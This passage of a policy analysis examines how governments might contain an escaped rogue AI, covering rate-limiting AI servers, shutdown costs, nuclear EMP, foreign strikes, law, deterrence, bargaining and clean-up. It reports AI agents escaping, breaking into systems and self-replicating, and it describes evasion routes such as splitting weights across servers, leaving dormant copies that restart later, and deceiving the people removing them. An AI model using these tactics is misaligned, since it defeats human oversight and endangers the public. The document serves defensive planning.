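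Officials could also isolate the AI chips. Cloud companies might let servers with these chips communicate only with approved addresses, while phones, homes and ordinary websites stayed online. A milder version would limit how fast each server could send data, for example to 10 megabits per second. A server producing 10,000 tokens per second sends about 40 kilobytes of text per second before overhead, roughly a thirtieth of that limit. Most chatbots could therefore keep working, while copying Palisade's 54-gigabyte model to another site would take at least 12 hours. Services that generate video or train models across several sites would be disrupted more.

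This looks like the most useful form of disconnection against a large model that needs data-centre chips. It wouldn't stop copies from exchanging short messages, and a copy could get around the limit by splitting its weights between many servers, unless the company also monitored the combined total. It wouldn't affect smaller models on home computers or in data centres whose owners refused to take part.

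### What disconnection would cost

A Canadian outage gives some idea of how cutting connections would harm hospitals, payments and the response to a rogue AI. On 8 July 2022, staff at Rogers, one of the country's largest phone and internet companies, removed a routing filter during an upgrade, and a flood of routing information overwhelmed the main routers. More than 12 million customers lost service, many of them for about a day. Debit-card payments failed across the country, some people couldn't reach emergency services, and some hospitals told on-call staff to come in because the hospitals couldn't phone them if they were needed.

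The outage also disabled the network that Rogers engineers used to manage their equipment, so they took much longer to find the fault. They could get phones from rival companies that were still working, but in a national shutdown there might be none. Defenders would also struggle to distribute the software updates that close the flaws an AI had been using, so those flaws would still be open when the connections returned. Vermeer points out that people would have to organise the removal of the AI without the internet.

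The financial cost is uncertain because nobody has shut down the internet in a large rich country. The consultancy Deloitte estimated in a 2016 report for Facebook that each day of a temporary shutdown costs a highly connected country at least 1.9% of its daily GDP, and a moderately connected one about 1%. At these rates Iran, with an economy of roughly $350 billion a year, would have lost between about $9.6 million and $18 million a day, or roughly $0.8 billion to $1.6 billion over its 88-day shutdown. The real loss was probably larger, since a business can postpone its orders for a day or two but not for three months.

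The table below applies Deloitte's higher rate to the annual output of the United States (about $31 trillion) and the world (about $120 trillion). The last column instead assumes that a complete shutdown would stop a fifth of all economic activity. That share is a guess, but companies rely on cloud software and electronic payments much more than they did in 2016.

| Shutdown | Loss at 1.9% of output | Loss at 20% of output |
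|---|---|---|
| United States, one day | $1.6 billion | $17 billion |
| United States, 30 days | $48 billion | $510 billion |
| World, one day | $6 billion | $66 billion |
| World, 30 days | $190 billion | $2 trillion |

None of these figures includes deaths, which would rise as hospitals ran short of medicines and emergency calls failed. On the higher estimate, even if officials were certain the threat was real, a 30-day global shutdown that averted a tenth of the harm from a rogue AI would be worthwhile only if the threatened loss exceeded $20 trillion. Limiting outbound data from AI servers for a few days should cost far less, so officials could justify it on much weaker evidence.

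## Destroying electronics with a high-altitude nuclear pulse

Cutting the networks leaves every infected machine in working order. A desperate government might instead try to wreck the machines across whole countries at once, without having to find them first. The usual proposal is to explode nuclear warheads so high up that no blast or radiation reaches people on the ground. The explosions would still send down an extremely strong burst of radio energy, called a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse (HEMP), which can damage electronics and power grids.

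### How the pulse forms

Vermeer takes most of his physics from Savage, Gilbert and Radasky (2010), in *The Early-Time (E1) High-Altitude Electromagnetic Pulse (HEMP) and Its Impact*, a study for Oak Ridge National Laboratory. They describe the process roughly as follows:

1. The explosion gives off gamma rays, which carry about a thousandth of its energy and spread out at the speed of light.
2. Between about 40 and 20 kilometres above the ground, the gamma rays hit air molecules and knock electrons loose.
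3. The Earth's magnetic field bends the paths of these electrons. Their combined movement works like the current in a giant aerial and produces a radio wave.
4. The wave travels downwards at the same speed as the gamma rays, so each new layer of air adds to its strength.

This first part of the pulse, E1, peaks within a few billionths of a second. Savage and colleagues calculate that E1 from a 500-kiloton warhead contains only 1,457 kilowatt-hours in total, enough to supply a typical American home for 53 days. It does damage because it delivers that energy almost instantly. A bigger bomb doesn't make E1 much stronger, because the gamma rays also make the air conduct electricity, which limits the field.

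Two slower parts follow. Horton (2019), in *EPRI Electromagnetic Pulse Research Overview*, gives typical strengths at the worst location on the ground:

| Part | Cause | Duration | Strength | Main harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E1 | Gamma rays hitting the upper air | Up to a millionth of a second | 50,000 volts per metre | Electronics, power-line insulators |
| E2 | Scattered gamma rays and neutrons | Up to about a second | 100 volts per metre | Similar to nearby lightning; little expected on high-voltage grids |
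| E3 | Distortion of the Earth's magnetic field | Minutes | Tens of volts per *kilometre* | Transformers, grid voltage |

E1 harms electronics because even a short wire picks up a large voltage. At 50,000 volts per metre, one centimetre of wire can pick up 500 volts, and many chips run on one or two. E3 is far too weak to affect a short wire, but at 20 volts per kilometre it puts 6,000 volts along a 300-kilometre power line. This drives a nearly steady current that makes transformers overheat and draw extra power, and the voltage of the whole grid may collapse.

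### Starfish Prime

The best-known real case is Starfish Prime, an American test on the night of 8 July 1962, Hawaiian time. A 1.4-megaton warhead exploded 400 kilometres above the Pacific, and some street lights in Honolulu, 1,445 kilometres away, went out.

Vittitoe (1989), in *Did High-Altitude EMP Cause the Hawaiian Streetlight Incident?*, concluded that the pulse caused the streetlight failures. About 30 strings of lights failed, or some 300 lamps, whereas a severe storm typically knocked out about four strings. But these were only about 1% of the city's street lights, and the damage was to cheap, coin-sized fuses rather than the bulbs. Vittitoe estimated that the pulse was barely strong enough to break the fuses, and mainly on circuits whose angle to the pulse made them more vulnerable.

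Savage and colleagues add that burglar alarms and air-raid sirens went off and a microwave telephone link failed. Similar Soviet tests over land in the same year damaged power-line insulators and diesel generators, and a buried communications cable failed more than 600 kilometres away.

None of this is a good guide to what a pulse would do today. Hawaii was near the edge of the affected area, so it got a weak pulse. The equipment of 1962 also used valves and heavy mechanical relays, which were much tougher than microchips. Nobody has exposed a modern city or data centre to a real pulse.

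### Whether the AI's computers would fail

Vermeer argues that a HEMP attack could work against a rogue AI only if four things were true:

- The pulse damages or disrupts the equipment the AI depends on.
- The United States has enough suitable warheads and missiles.
- The attack harms the AI more than it harms people's efforts to survive.
- Other countries don't respond with a massive nuclear attack.

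The damage to equipment is uncertain mainly because most computers are indoors. Engineers measure shielding in decibels, and a shield of *d* decibels divides the field strength by 10^(*d*/20). Vermeer cites US government guidance that a windowless building with metal siding provides 20 decibels, which is a tenfold reduction. Masonry and concrete provide less. The table multiplies the field strength by the length of a wire, ignoring its angle and any other protection:

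| Location | Field outdoors | 10 cm wire outdoors | 10 cm wire behind 20 decibels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest point | 50,000 volts per metre | 5,000 volts | 500 volts |
| 75% of peak | 37,500 volts per metre | 3,750 volts | 375 volts |
| Average over the exposed area | About 5,200 volts per metre | 520 volts | 52 volts |

The average comes from Savage and colleagues' example of a burst at 75 kilometres, where the typical field was about a tenth of the peak. Even 52 volts could be too much for an unprotected chip, but a server's metal case provides some further shielding, and most modern electronics have some protection against static shocks. Vermeer thinks large computing facilities may be especially well shielded, and he sees no practical way to find out except by setting off a real pulse.

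Cables are a weak point, because a long wire outside the building collects much more energy and carries it indoors. Optical fibre without metal parts doesn't conduct the pulse, so a data centre's power supply is probably more vulnerable than its network links. Cooling equipment on the roof is also exposed, and servers have to shut down if they overheat. A pulse might therefore stop some data centres without damaging their AI chips.

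Power grids are more exposed because much of their equipment is outdoors, on long lines. The most detailed public evidence comes from the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a nonprofit research organisation. An earlier EPRI study found that E3 alone could cause a voltage collapse across several states or more, but not nationwide. EPRI (2019) then finished a three-year project that added laboratory tests and scenarios from Los Alamos National Laboratory. According to EPRI Journal's *New EPRI Research Outlines Possible Impacts and How to Protect Against Them*, damage to important substation equipment could seriously disrupt the transmission system but was unlikely to cause a long nationwide blackout.

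The Electromagnetic Defense Task Force's *Technical Review of Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) Report* (2019) disagreed, warning that relying on EPRI's methods and conclusions would leave the grid without effective protection. EPRI's members supply about 90% of US electricity, according to EPRI's *Written Testimony* to the Senate, and utilities might have to pay for better protection. That is a reason for some caution about EPRI's conclusions, but it isn't evidence that the tests were wrong.

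For responding to a rogue AI, the study's scope matters more than this dispute. EPRI examined a single explosion, as EEI's *EPRI EMP Report & Grid Security* notes, while Vermeer's scenarios involve dozens. EPRI also examined only the transmission system, but Horton, who worked on the research, told EPRI Journal that a real pulse "would hit everything". EPRI's fairly reassuring result is therefore weak evidence of what a deliberate attempt to cover a continent would do.

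Newer work has mostly tested individual parts of the power system. Sandia National Laboratories engineers applied pulses of 20,000 to 80,000 volts to the coils that open circuit breakers, and the coils kept working (*Early-Time E1 High-Altitude Electromagnetic Pulse Effects on Trip Coils*, 2020). *EMP Testing of UL489 Circuit Breakers* (Bowman, Baca and Guttromson, 2022) describes a wider Sandia programme on power-station components. Oak Ridge researchers have built a simulation tool that utilities can use to predict effects on their own plants (*Oak Ridge researchers guide study of high-altitude EMP threats to power plants*, Daily Energy Insider). This work should improve estimates for the grid, but it doesn't answer the question about AI servers.

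So the grid could well fail while many data centres survived. Those data centres would keep running on backup power unless their generators failed too. Some generators did fail in the Soviet tests, but officials couldn't count on that happening.

### Whether there are enough warheads

A single explosion can expose a large area, but mostly to weak fields. In the 75-kilometre example, the pulse reaches everything within 973 kilometres, an area of about 3 million square kilometres. Vermeer estimates that the field exceeds 75% of its peak over only about 100,000 square kilometres, roughly 3% of that area. A burst at an altitude of 500 kilometres would reach everything within about 2,400 kilometres, but its peak field would be weaker.

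The number of explosions follows from dividing the land by the area of strong fields:

- The contiguous United States covers about 8 million square kilometres, and 8,000,000 ÷ 100,000 = 80. Vermeer gives a range of 50 to 100.
- The Earth's land covers about 150 million square kilometres. A tenth of that is 15 million, and 15,000,000 ÷ 100,000 = 150.
- Covering all the land would take about 1,500.

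Vermeer read the 100,000 figure off a graph, so these estimates are rough. They are probably also too low, because the areas have to overlap to leave no gaps. Even perfect circles in the most efficient pattern need about 21% more, which raises the estimates from 80 to 97 and from 150 to 181. The real areas are harder to fit together because the strongest fields form a crescent to one side of the point below the explosion, as Savage and colleagues' maps show.

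The United States has about 3,700 warheads in its stockpile, in theory enough to cover a tenth of the world's land. But each warhead has to be on a suitable missile and explode at the right height, and most were presumably designed to explode on or near the ground. Vermeer adds that the explosions must be spaced apart, by an unknown length of time, because each one ionises the air and weakens the next pulse. An AI could use the gap to switch off some of its machines, which would make them harder to damage.

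Supply would be much less of a problem if the targets were a few clusters of data centres. One explosion in the right place could cover all the data centres in northern Virginia, along with Washington and Baltimore.

### Whether people would suffer more than the AI

Even a fairly successful attack might set the AI back only briefly. Suppose it has 1,000 copies, 80% of them in areas with strong fields, and the pulse disables nine out of ten machines there. That destroys 720 copies and leaves 280. If the survivors doubled every week, there would be 1,000 again in 13 days. They would probably spread more slowly because so many networks and machines would be broken. But a file of weights on an unplugged drive could well survive and be used to restart the AI months later.

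People would have to hunt for the remaining copies without much of their electricity, and the outages would soon cut off running water and telephones. Large transformers often take more than a year to replace. Satellites might not reliably replace the damaged networks either. *Sixty Years After, Physicists Model Electromagnetic Pulse of a Once-Secret Nuclear Test* (Boatman, 2022) reports that the Starfish Prime test damaged at least a third of the 24 satellites then in orbit. That bomb exploded well above the best height for a strong E1 pulse, so lower explosions might do less harm in space.

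Vermeer can imagine using HEMP as an absolute last resort, especially against an AI that controls many robots or other physical machines, which nobody could stop by disconnecting a data centre. It might not work even then. Savage and colleagues doubt that more than a very small fraction of vehicles would suddenly stop working, and robots with short wires inside metal bodies might be about as resistant. If the power stayed off, vehicles would eventually run out of fuel, including ambulances.

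### Whether other countries would retaliate

To use a pulse against a rogue AI running worldwide, the United States would have to explode nuclear weapons above other countries and cripple their infrastructure. Vermeer warns that without communication between governments and a credible signal of American intentions, this would look exactly like a pre-emptive nuclear strike. Nuclear-armed rivals and partners might retaliate with nuclear weapons.

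Another government probably couldn't tell in time whether a missile was meant to disable a rogue AI or to start a nuclear war. A missile on its way to explode above Chinese data centres looks much like one aimed at Chinese missile silos, and its flight would take about half an hour. The pulse wouldn't reassure anyone, because a real first strike might begin with one to disable communications. An American president could telephone Beijing and explain, but Chinese leaders would have to trust the caller when a hostile AI might be faking calls. The private channel to China that players wanted in RAND's exercise would probably help only if both governments had discussed this exact situation beforehand.

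The United States could reduce the danger by acting only over its own territory and that of countries that agreed, but it would then miss copies of the AI everywhere else. The pulse would also cross borders. A burst 75 kilometres above Frankfurt, one of Europe's main data-centre hubs, would expose London, Paris and Warsaw as well, so one government's consent wouldn't be enough.

### Why local power cuts are better

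Vermeer thinks it may be extremely unlikely that all four conditions would hold, particularly if the effect has to be global. If officials can identify specific targets, he expects other measures, such as cutting the power to a cluster of data centres or to a region, to cause less collateral damage and carry less risk of massive retaliation.

For a well-shielded data centre, having the utility cut the power is a much better option than a pulse, which might stop the site mainly by bringing down the grid around it. The utility can disconnect that site alone and reconnect it if the alarm was false. Neither method is certain to stop the backup generators. If officials don't know where the copies are, a utility can't target them, but a pulse would then have to cover huge areas, which requires the most warheads and carries the highest risk of nuclear war.

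In the remaining case, officials have found the site but the host country's government refuses to switch it off. Even then, a conventional strike on the building would do far less damage than a pulse reaching almost a thousand kilometres in every direction.

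## Strikes abroad, retaliation and bargaining

A government can order a shutdown only on its own territory. To shut down copies of a rogue AI running abroad, it needs the host government's help, which it may not get. Officials there may not believe the evidence, or they may hope to capture the AI and use it. Their country's banks and tax office may depend on the data centre running the AI. Or the officials may be willing to help but lack people who know how.

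A single refusal could undo much of the work done elsewhere, because the surviving copies can break into machines in other countries again.

### A data centre in an uncooperative country

Suppose that shutdowns in most of the world have left 1,000 copies of a rogue AI, each on its own server. Of these, 900 are in one commercial data centre abroad, and the host country's government has done nothing about them. The other 100 are hidden in various places. If the number of copies doubles every week, different measures would gain the following amounts of time:

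| Measure | Copies left worldwide | Time until there are 1,000 again | Risk of war |
|---|---|---|---|
| The host agrees to shut the site down | 100 | 23 days | Very low |
| A cyber operation disables 11% of the copies there | 901 | 1 day | Low |
| A cyber operation disables 90% of the copies there | 190 | 17 days | Low to moderate |
| A missile strike destroys the site | 100 | 23 days | High |

The last column is only a rough judgement. But the table shows that a strike gains no more time than persuading the host to turn the servers off, so persuasion is worth a few days' effort.

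**Request and evidence.** The host's officials are more likely to act on evidence they can check themselves. The data centre's operator could use the times and network addresses of the attacks to look up the customer, and a digital fingerprint of the weights file to search the servers for copies. Sharing this evidence does little harm, though it may reveal how investigators found the AI, and the AI could be reading the host government's email. The main drawback is delay. In the nine days that the Medicare warning took to reach the Australian prime minister's office, 1,000 copies would become about 2,400.

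Another government could offer to buy all 900 servers. A server with eight Nvidia H100 chips costs very roughly $300,000, so the total would be about $270 million, the price of a few modern fighter jets. The offer might satisfy a host that is worried about its businesses, but not one that wants the AI.

Sanctions would be slower. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) suggests that powerful states could block the supply of the best AI chips for months or years. But the chips already in the data centre would keep working, and a month of sanctions would give the AI time to grow about 20-fold. Sanctions are therefore more useful as a threat that persuades the host country to act within days. Other countries could also block traffic from the data centre at their own borders without anyone's permission, although the AI might relay its messages through hacked machines elsewhere.

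**Covert cyber action.** Government hackers could break into the data centre and suspend the AI's servers or cut their network access. Japanese law allows the authorities to use "remote access and neutralization measures", according to Lawfare, a publication on national security law. But hackers usually need weeks or months to prepare their access, and an AI that is good at hacking may have fixed the flaws they planned to use.

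The 11% in the table comes from Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges around 2010. *Refining MAIM* (2025), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), says the worm probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. Its makers wanted to stay hidden, so hackers in an emergency might do better. They could also do unexpected harm to the site's other customers. If the host country discovered the operation, it might see the hack as the start of a larger attack, especially if its military used the same site.

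**Physical strike.** Commercial data centres are already military targets. On 1 March 2026, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and a third in Bahrain was also damaged (Moffet and Travers, *AWS in the Cross-Hairs*, 2026). *Clouds of war* (2026), from the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, calls this the first documented deliberate attack on such sites in a military operation. Regional outages followed, according to Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations*. A strike on the site in the example would likewise cut off its other customers. It could kill staff, and it would destroy evidence about where the remaining 100 copies were.

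Unlike the Gulf states, the United States and China have nuclear weapons, and most of their data centres are inside their own borders. The Modern War Institute's *Data Center Warfare* points out that this location protects them from all but the most aggressive attacks. Jacob Stokes recommended in CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (August 2026) that the United States rehearse when and how it might stop China from developing artificial general intelligence. According to a Taiwanese news report, 蕃新聞's *美智庫竟把「轟炸中國AI資料中心」列入選項 胡錫進警告：真打就反擊美本土* (2026), he included strikes on Chinese data centres among the possibilities at an event a week later, while accepting that they could lead to all-out war. Hu Xijin, a former editor of the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times*, replied that China should treat such a strike as a declaration of war and hit targets in the United States. Hu doesn't speak for the Chinese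 government, but it would be unwise to count on a milder response.

The risk of war is probably the largest cost of striking a nuclear power. Suppose, with illustrative numbers, that a war would cost $10 trillion, and that a strike has a 5% chance of starting one and a cyber operation 1%. The expected cost of war is then $500 billion for the strike and $100 billion for the cyber operation, a difference of $400 billion. If the cyber operation can disable 90% of the copies, the strike gains about six and a half more days, and each would have to be worth about $60 billion to justify the strike. That is close to the higher estimate of what a day without the internet would cost the world. If the cyber operation can disable only 11%, the strike gains 22 more days, and each would have to be worth about $18 billion.

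### What international law allows

The United Nations Charter prohibits force against another state's territory. *Protecting State Sovereignty in the Age of Emerging Technologies* (Terranova, 2023) lists three exceptions: the host consents, the UN Security Council authorises the force, or the state using force is defending itself. Any of the Council's five permanent members, which include the United States and China, can veto an authorisation.

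Suspending some servers would not usually count as force. Gary Corn and Robert Taylor write in *Sovereignty in the Age of Cyber* that there is general agreement only that cyber operations count as force when they cause or threaten death, injury or significant destruction. But a milder operation might still violate the host's sovereignty. Britain's attorney general argued in 2018 that no specific rule of sovereignty exists for cyber operations. France, the Netherlands and several other countries disagree, and Schmitt (2020) finds their view more defensible in *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities and the International Law of Sovereignty and Intervention*. Most Western governments judge an operation by its effects, such as physical damage or a loss of function, so disabling 900 servers would probably need a legal justification.

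Without the host's consent, the justification depends largely on why the host did nothing. If it was unwilling to act, the responding government might rely on *countermeasures*, which are normally unlawful acts that a state may use to make another state stop breaking the law. Schmitt explains that a state is responsible only for conduct attributable to it, so the AI's attacks would not normally count as the host's own acts. The host's refusal to stop them might still break the law, because the International Court of Justice held in 1949 that a state must not knowingly allow others to use its territory to violate other states' rights. Governments disagree about how far this duty applies to cyberspace.

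CCDCOE's *Scenario 05*, an exercise from a NATO-affiliated cyber defence centre, covers a similar case. A state asks another country for cooperation, gets none and breaks into that country's networks, where it finds that military personnel carried out some of the attacks. Investigators looking for a rogue AI might find no soldier or official involved, and the refusal to help would then be the only possible breach. King Stubb & Kasiva's *Cyber Operations, Artificial Intelligence and the Law of State Responsibility* notes that countermeasures must also be proportionate and, where possible, reversible. They can't include force. Suspending servers fits these limits much better than wiping them.

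If the host was unable to act, it may not have broken any rule, in which case countermeasures wouldn't be available. The responding government could instead plead *necessity*, which doesn't require anyone to have done wrong. The UN's International Law Commission sets strict conditions for this plea. The act must be the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent danger. It also must not seriously harm an essential interest of the other country, so a strike on a data centre that also ran the host's hospitals could fail the test. A state can't use the plea if it contributed to the danger, which could prevent a government from using it if its own agencies had released the AI or approved the test from which it escaped.

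Necessity is probably the best legal argument for a limited cyber operation against a rogue AI, but most lawyers don't think it can justify a missile strike. A government that launched one would have to claim self-defence against an "armed attack". Terranova uses the term to include cyberattacks that kill people or cause significant damage. The law is unsettled on whether an attack can qualify if no person or government launched it.

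Under the disputed "unwilling or unable" doctrine, a state may also use force in self-defence in a country that did not attack it, if a non-state group attacks from there and the government won't or can't stop the group. Supporters trace the idea to 1837, when British forces crossed into the United States to attack the *Caroline*, a steamer that was supplying Canadian rebels. A survey that Terranova cites found ten states that had explicitly endorsed the doctrine, including the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Syria, Venezuela, Ecuador and Cuba were among the states that objected when a US-led coalition used force against Islamic State in Syria. Russia invoked the doctrine against Chechen fighters in Georgia in 2002 but condemned the coalition's use of it in 2014.

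The doctrine lets the attacking state judge for itself whether the host is unwilling or unable. Terranova worries that this would expose the poorest countries to attack, since they are the least able to stop hostile AI, and proposes dropping the word "unable". The change would probably have little downside in practice, because a government that wants to stop an AI and can't has good reason to accept foreign help. Rich countries should also be careful about the precedent. If American officials spent days getting a court order to shut down a data centre in Virginia, another country could argue that the United States was unable to act.

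### Mutual assured AI malfunction

Most published work on attacking foreign AI is about projects that people still control. The best-known proposal is *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang. They argue that no great power would let a rival build superintelligence, an AI far better than people at nearly every intellectual task, because the rival might come to dominate everyone else or might lose control of the AI and endanger everyone. Each power would therefore threaten to sabotage the other's project. They call this "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. They say they are describing a situation that may soon exist, not advocating attacks.

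The sabotage could begin covertly, for example by corrupting a training run, then escalate to open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, to strikes on data centres. Hendrycks suggests that the trigger might be a large number of AIs doing AI research without human involvement. The hope is that each government will expect sabotage and so never start such a project.

Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND doubt that the threat of sabotage gives a government enough reason to stop its project. If the government gives up, it loses the project just as it would to sabotage, so it might as well carry on. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat is useful even if the government carries on, because it would spend money and time protecting the project and might choose less dangerous methods to avoid the worst attacks.

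MIRI's essay also objects that foreign governments can't easily see when a project crosses the line, and that they may have to threaten an attack just to get inspectors in. It adds that sabotage would probably delay a project without ending it. In exercises the essay describes, the American and Chinese players often sabotaged each other's projects, but both kept making progress. *Can the U.S. and China Deny AI* uses a quantitative model and similarly concludes that destroying even a large amount of computing power would delay either country by only a few years.

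Hendrycks and Khoja hope only to gain some years in which governments can agree on inspections, which weakens the objection about delay. They also argue that a threat can work without a precise trigger. American generals have said that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, and no country has tested where the limit is. But this comparison is a little too favourable to their argument, because everyone would notice a national blackout, whereas an automated research project could look much like ordinary software development.

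More seriously, MAIM depends on imperfect security. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) points out that projects would need enough security to keep their models away from criminals but not enough to keep rival governments out. If security became too good for cyber sabotage, governments could threaten only missile strikes, a situation that *Against racing to AGI* (2025) calls dangerously unstable. But weak security makes it easier for a model to steal its own weights and escape, so MAIM could make a rogue AI more likely.

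Other analysts prefer not to rely on threats. Michael Mazarr proposes mutual restraint in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. David Frelinger and Karl Mueller, in *The AGI Rideout Strategy* (2026), want the American AI industry to be able to survive an attack. But spare data centres and backup power would also help a rogue AI survive an attempt to shut it down.

### Why the threat doesn't carry over to a rogue AI

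MAIM can work only on a government that can still stop the dangerous project. Once the AI has escaped, the government that built it may be a victim like any other, and a threat can't make it stop an AI it no longer knows how to stop. The targets also differ. Hendrycks and Khoja stress that leading AI projects need huge data centres that are hard to hide, but a rogue AI could be running on many smaller sites in countries that had no part in creating it.

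*Superintelligence Strategy* also distinguishes rival states from less predictable actors, such as terrorists. It recommends keeping dangerous capabilities from the less predictable actors instead of relying on threats. A rogue AI would probably be even less predictable, and it would already have those capabilities.

The threat could even make an escape harder to contain. A government that expected a missile strike if it lost control of an AI would have a strong reason to keep the escape secret, which would delay foreign help during the days when it was most useful. Threats would be more helpful against a government that knowingly sheltered copies of the AI, if other countries promised not to attack governments that reported an escape quickly.

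### Whether retaliation has a target

States usually retaliate to discourage whoever ordered an attack from ordering another. If no human ordered the attack, punishing the country it came from won't discourage the AI, and the attacked state may need that country's soldiers and investigators to help stop the AI.

A state may still be legally responsible for what a rogue AI does. Schmitt argues that when a military unit uses an autonomous cyber weapon, its state is responsible for the operation even if the unit couldn't have foreseen the consequences. This would cover an AI that a country's cyber command released and then lost control of. It wouldn't normally cover one that escaped from a private company, unless the company was acting on the state's instructions.

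Australia responded to the Medicare breach by planning new rules for companies rather than retaliating against the United States. *When AI Escapes* (Limbago, 2026) notes that OpenAI had also taken responsibility for the Hugging Face break-in. Fines and compensation may make companies more careful, but they come too late to stop copies that are already running.

A strike on the machines running the AI differs from retaliation because it aims to stop the AI, not to punish anyone. Officials therefore don't need to know who launched the AI, but they do need to know that they are hitting the right machines. The government of the country where the machines are located may not care whether a missile strike on its territory was meant as punishment.

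### Whether an AI could be deterred

It might be possible to threaten the AI itself. MIRI's essay lists seven conditions for deterring a government. A rogue AI would meet few of them reliably:

| Condition | In the case of a rogue AI |
|---|---|
| The unwanted act always crosses the red line | Possible for a specific act, such as attacking a power grid |
| Others can see when that happens | Often, if the act does visible damage |
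| The red line is clear to the other side | Only if the messages reach all the copies |
| The threatened response is within the defender's power | Doubtful if nobody can find the copies |
| The defender would really carry it out | Very likely |
| The punishment outweighs the gain | Unknown, because it depends on what the AI wants |
| The other side responds to costs and benefits | Plausible, but nobody knows how it would weigh them |

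The fifth condition is less helpful than it looks, because deterrence also requires a promise not to punish the other side if it holds back. If governments intend to delete every copy of the AI whatever it does, it has nothing to lose by attacking the power grid.

The loss of individual copies might not matter much to the AI either. In July 2026 some of OpenAI's agents risked their own tasks to help the rest. This suggests that threatening one copy may not influence the others, but the evidence is weak because those agents were pursuing test scores rather than trying to survive.

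Good defences may not discourage an AI even when they stop most of its attacks. In a collection of papers, *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Mueller explains that an attacker has little reason to hold back from an attack that takes very few resources, even if it will almost certainly fail. An AI loses almost nothing when a break-in fails. Better defences would still reduce the number of successful attacks.

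### Offering terms

If a threat must come with a promise to work, officials who threaten the AI would already be bargaining with it. They might ask it to leave hospitals and power grids alone, to stop copying itself or to reveal where its copies are. In return, they could offer it computing power or promise to store its weights instead of deleting them. Little published work considers such bargaining in detail, and Vermeer's study of extreme measures doesn't cover it.

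The main argument for talking to the AI is that it does little damage compared with a national blackout or a missile strike. Even a failed negotiation might reveal what the AI wants, how its copies communicate and whether they act as a group. Some aims might be easy to satisfy. For example, cancelling the impossible test tasks that preceded the Hugging Face attack might have removed the agents' reason for it, although nobody tried this.

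Bargaining is impossible if the AI doesn't answer, as in RAND's exercise, where the agents communicated with no one. It is also unclear whether one copy could make an agreement for the rest, since copies with identical weights may have different instructions and memories, and some may be offline when the agreement is made. Giving the AI computing power or money could help it survive by running more copies, and other AIs might learn that escaping brings rewards.

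Even an AI that wanted a deal would have to trust governments to keep it. Let *q* be the AI's estimate of the probability that governments keep their promise, and *s* its chance of getting what it wants by fighting on. If the deal is worth *D* to the AI and full success is worth *W*, accepting is better when *q* × *D* > *s* × *W*. If the deal is worth half as much as success, an AI with a 10% chance of success should accept if it thinks governments are more than 20% likely to keep their word. If investigators find more copies and reduce its chance of success to 2%, it should accept if it thinks they are more than 4% likely to do so.

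Finding and shutting down copies therefore makes a deal more attractive to the AI. It also makes governments' promise less credible, because they have less reason to honour it once the danger has nearly passed. No court could force them to honour it, and voters might be furious if they did. A neutral country or company could keep the stored weights, but it could also use them to restart the AI.

Governments would have an even harder time checking the AI's side of the bargain. They can confirm that a copy it reveals is real, but they can't rule out others. In the earlier example, the AI could hand over the 900 copies in the data centre, hide the other 100 and be back to 1,000 in 23 days. Exchanging small concessions in stages would limit what governments lose if the AI cheats, but they still couldn't rule out hidden copies at the last stage.

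Deals are therefore most practical when a breach is quickly visible. Officials could ask the AI not to attack hospitals for a week and offer not to disconnect a particular data centre during that time. If a hospital were attacked, they could end the deal immediately, though they might not know whether the AI was responsible. The AI could use the week to spread, so a truce makes sense only if people can use the time better than it can, for example by disconnecting water systems and fixing the flaws that the AI's copies exploit.

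## Removing the remaining copies and restoring services

Shutdowns, disconnections and truces only gain time, because any surviving copy of the AI can start spreading again once governments lift the restrictions. Gruetzemacher plans two stages after containment. In *threat neutralisation*, people delete the remaining copies or make them permanently harmless. In *recovery*, they restore services and repair the damage, including any caused by the response itself. The damage from the response grows as long as the restrictions last, so officials would be under heavy pressure to declare the removal finished.

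The two stages can overlap. If officials have cut off the electricity, for example, engineers could disconnect the networks before restoring it. Hospitals and water pumps would then have power again while the copies stayed isolated.

### Copies that wait

A hostile AI might leave inactive copies behind in case it is removed. An inactive copy uses no computing power, sends no messages and attacks nobody, so investigators would find none of the usual signs of infection. Gruetzemacher describes an AI that leaves behind a small program, which checks the news and restarts the AI when restrictions seem to be easing. The restarted AI might run slowly on poor hardware, but it would have information about how people responded the first time.

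That would take a lot of planning. For the next few years, a more likely problem is that somebody restores a copy by mistake, for instance from a backup made during the outbreak. Even OpenAI, searching its own computers, overlooked one version of its model for six days.

The size of the weights makes them easier to find. Most malicious programs are smaller than a photograph, while the model Palisade tested takes up 54 gigabytes. But data centres store many files that large, and searching for a known file's digital fingerprint finds only exact copies. If the model is public, thousands of businesses may have the same file for legitimate reasons. Investigators would then have to examine the harness, instructions and stored memories to tell a rogue copy from a customer's chatbot. They would also have to cancel stolen keys and accounts, the step OpenAI missed in July 2026.

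Some contained copies would still be running, and Gruetzemacher expects they might try to deceive or persuade the people removing them. Wiping a machine with separate, trusted equipment would be safer than relying on the machine's own software to report that it is clean. The surest method is to replace the computers and network equipment. At roughly $300,000 for a server with eight AI chips, replacing 100,000 servers would cost about $30 billion, and manufacturers would probably need many months to deliver them. Gruetzemacher doubts that any government would do this unless the AI had already come close to destroying civilisation.

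### How fast a clean-up has to work

In a simple model, surviving copies multiply by *g* in each round, which might be a week, and the clean-up removes a share *r* of them per round. The number of copies is then multiplied by *g* × (1 − *r*) each round, so it shrinks only if *r* exceeds 1 − 1/*g*. To use illustrative numbers, the clean-up must remove more than 50% of copies per round when *g* is 2 and more than 90% when *g* is 10. The threshold for blocking attempts to spread has the same form.

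The table shows how many rounds it would take to reduce 1,000 copies to an average of fewer than one. When *g* is 1, containment has completely stopped the AI from spreading.

| Share removed per round | *g* = 1 | *g* = 2 | *g* = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 | Never | Never |
| 75% | 5 | 10 | Never |
| 90% | 4 | 5 | Never |
| 95% | 3 | 4 | 10 |
| 99% | 2 | 2 | 4 |

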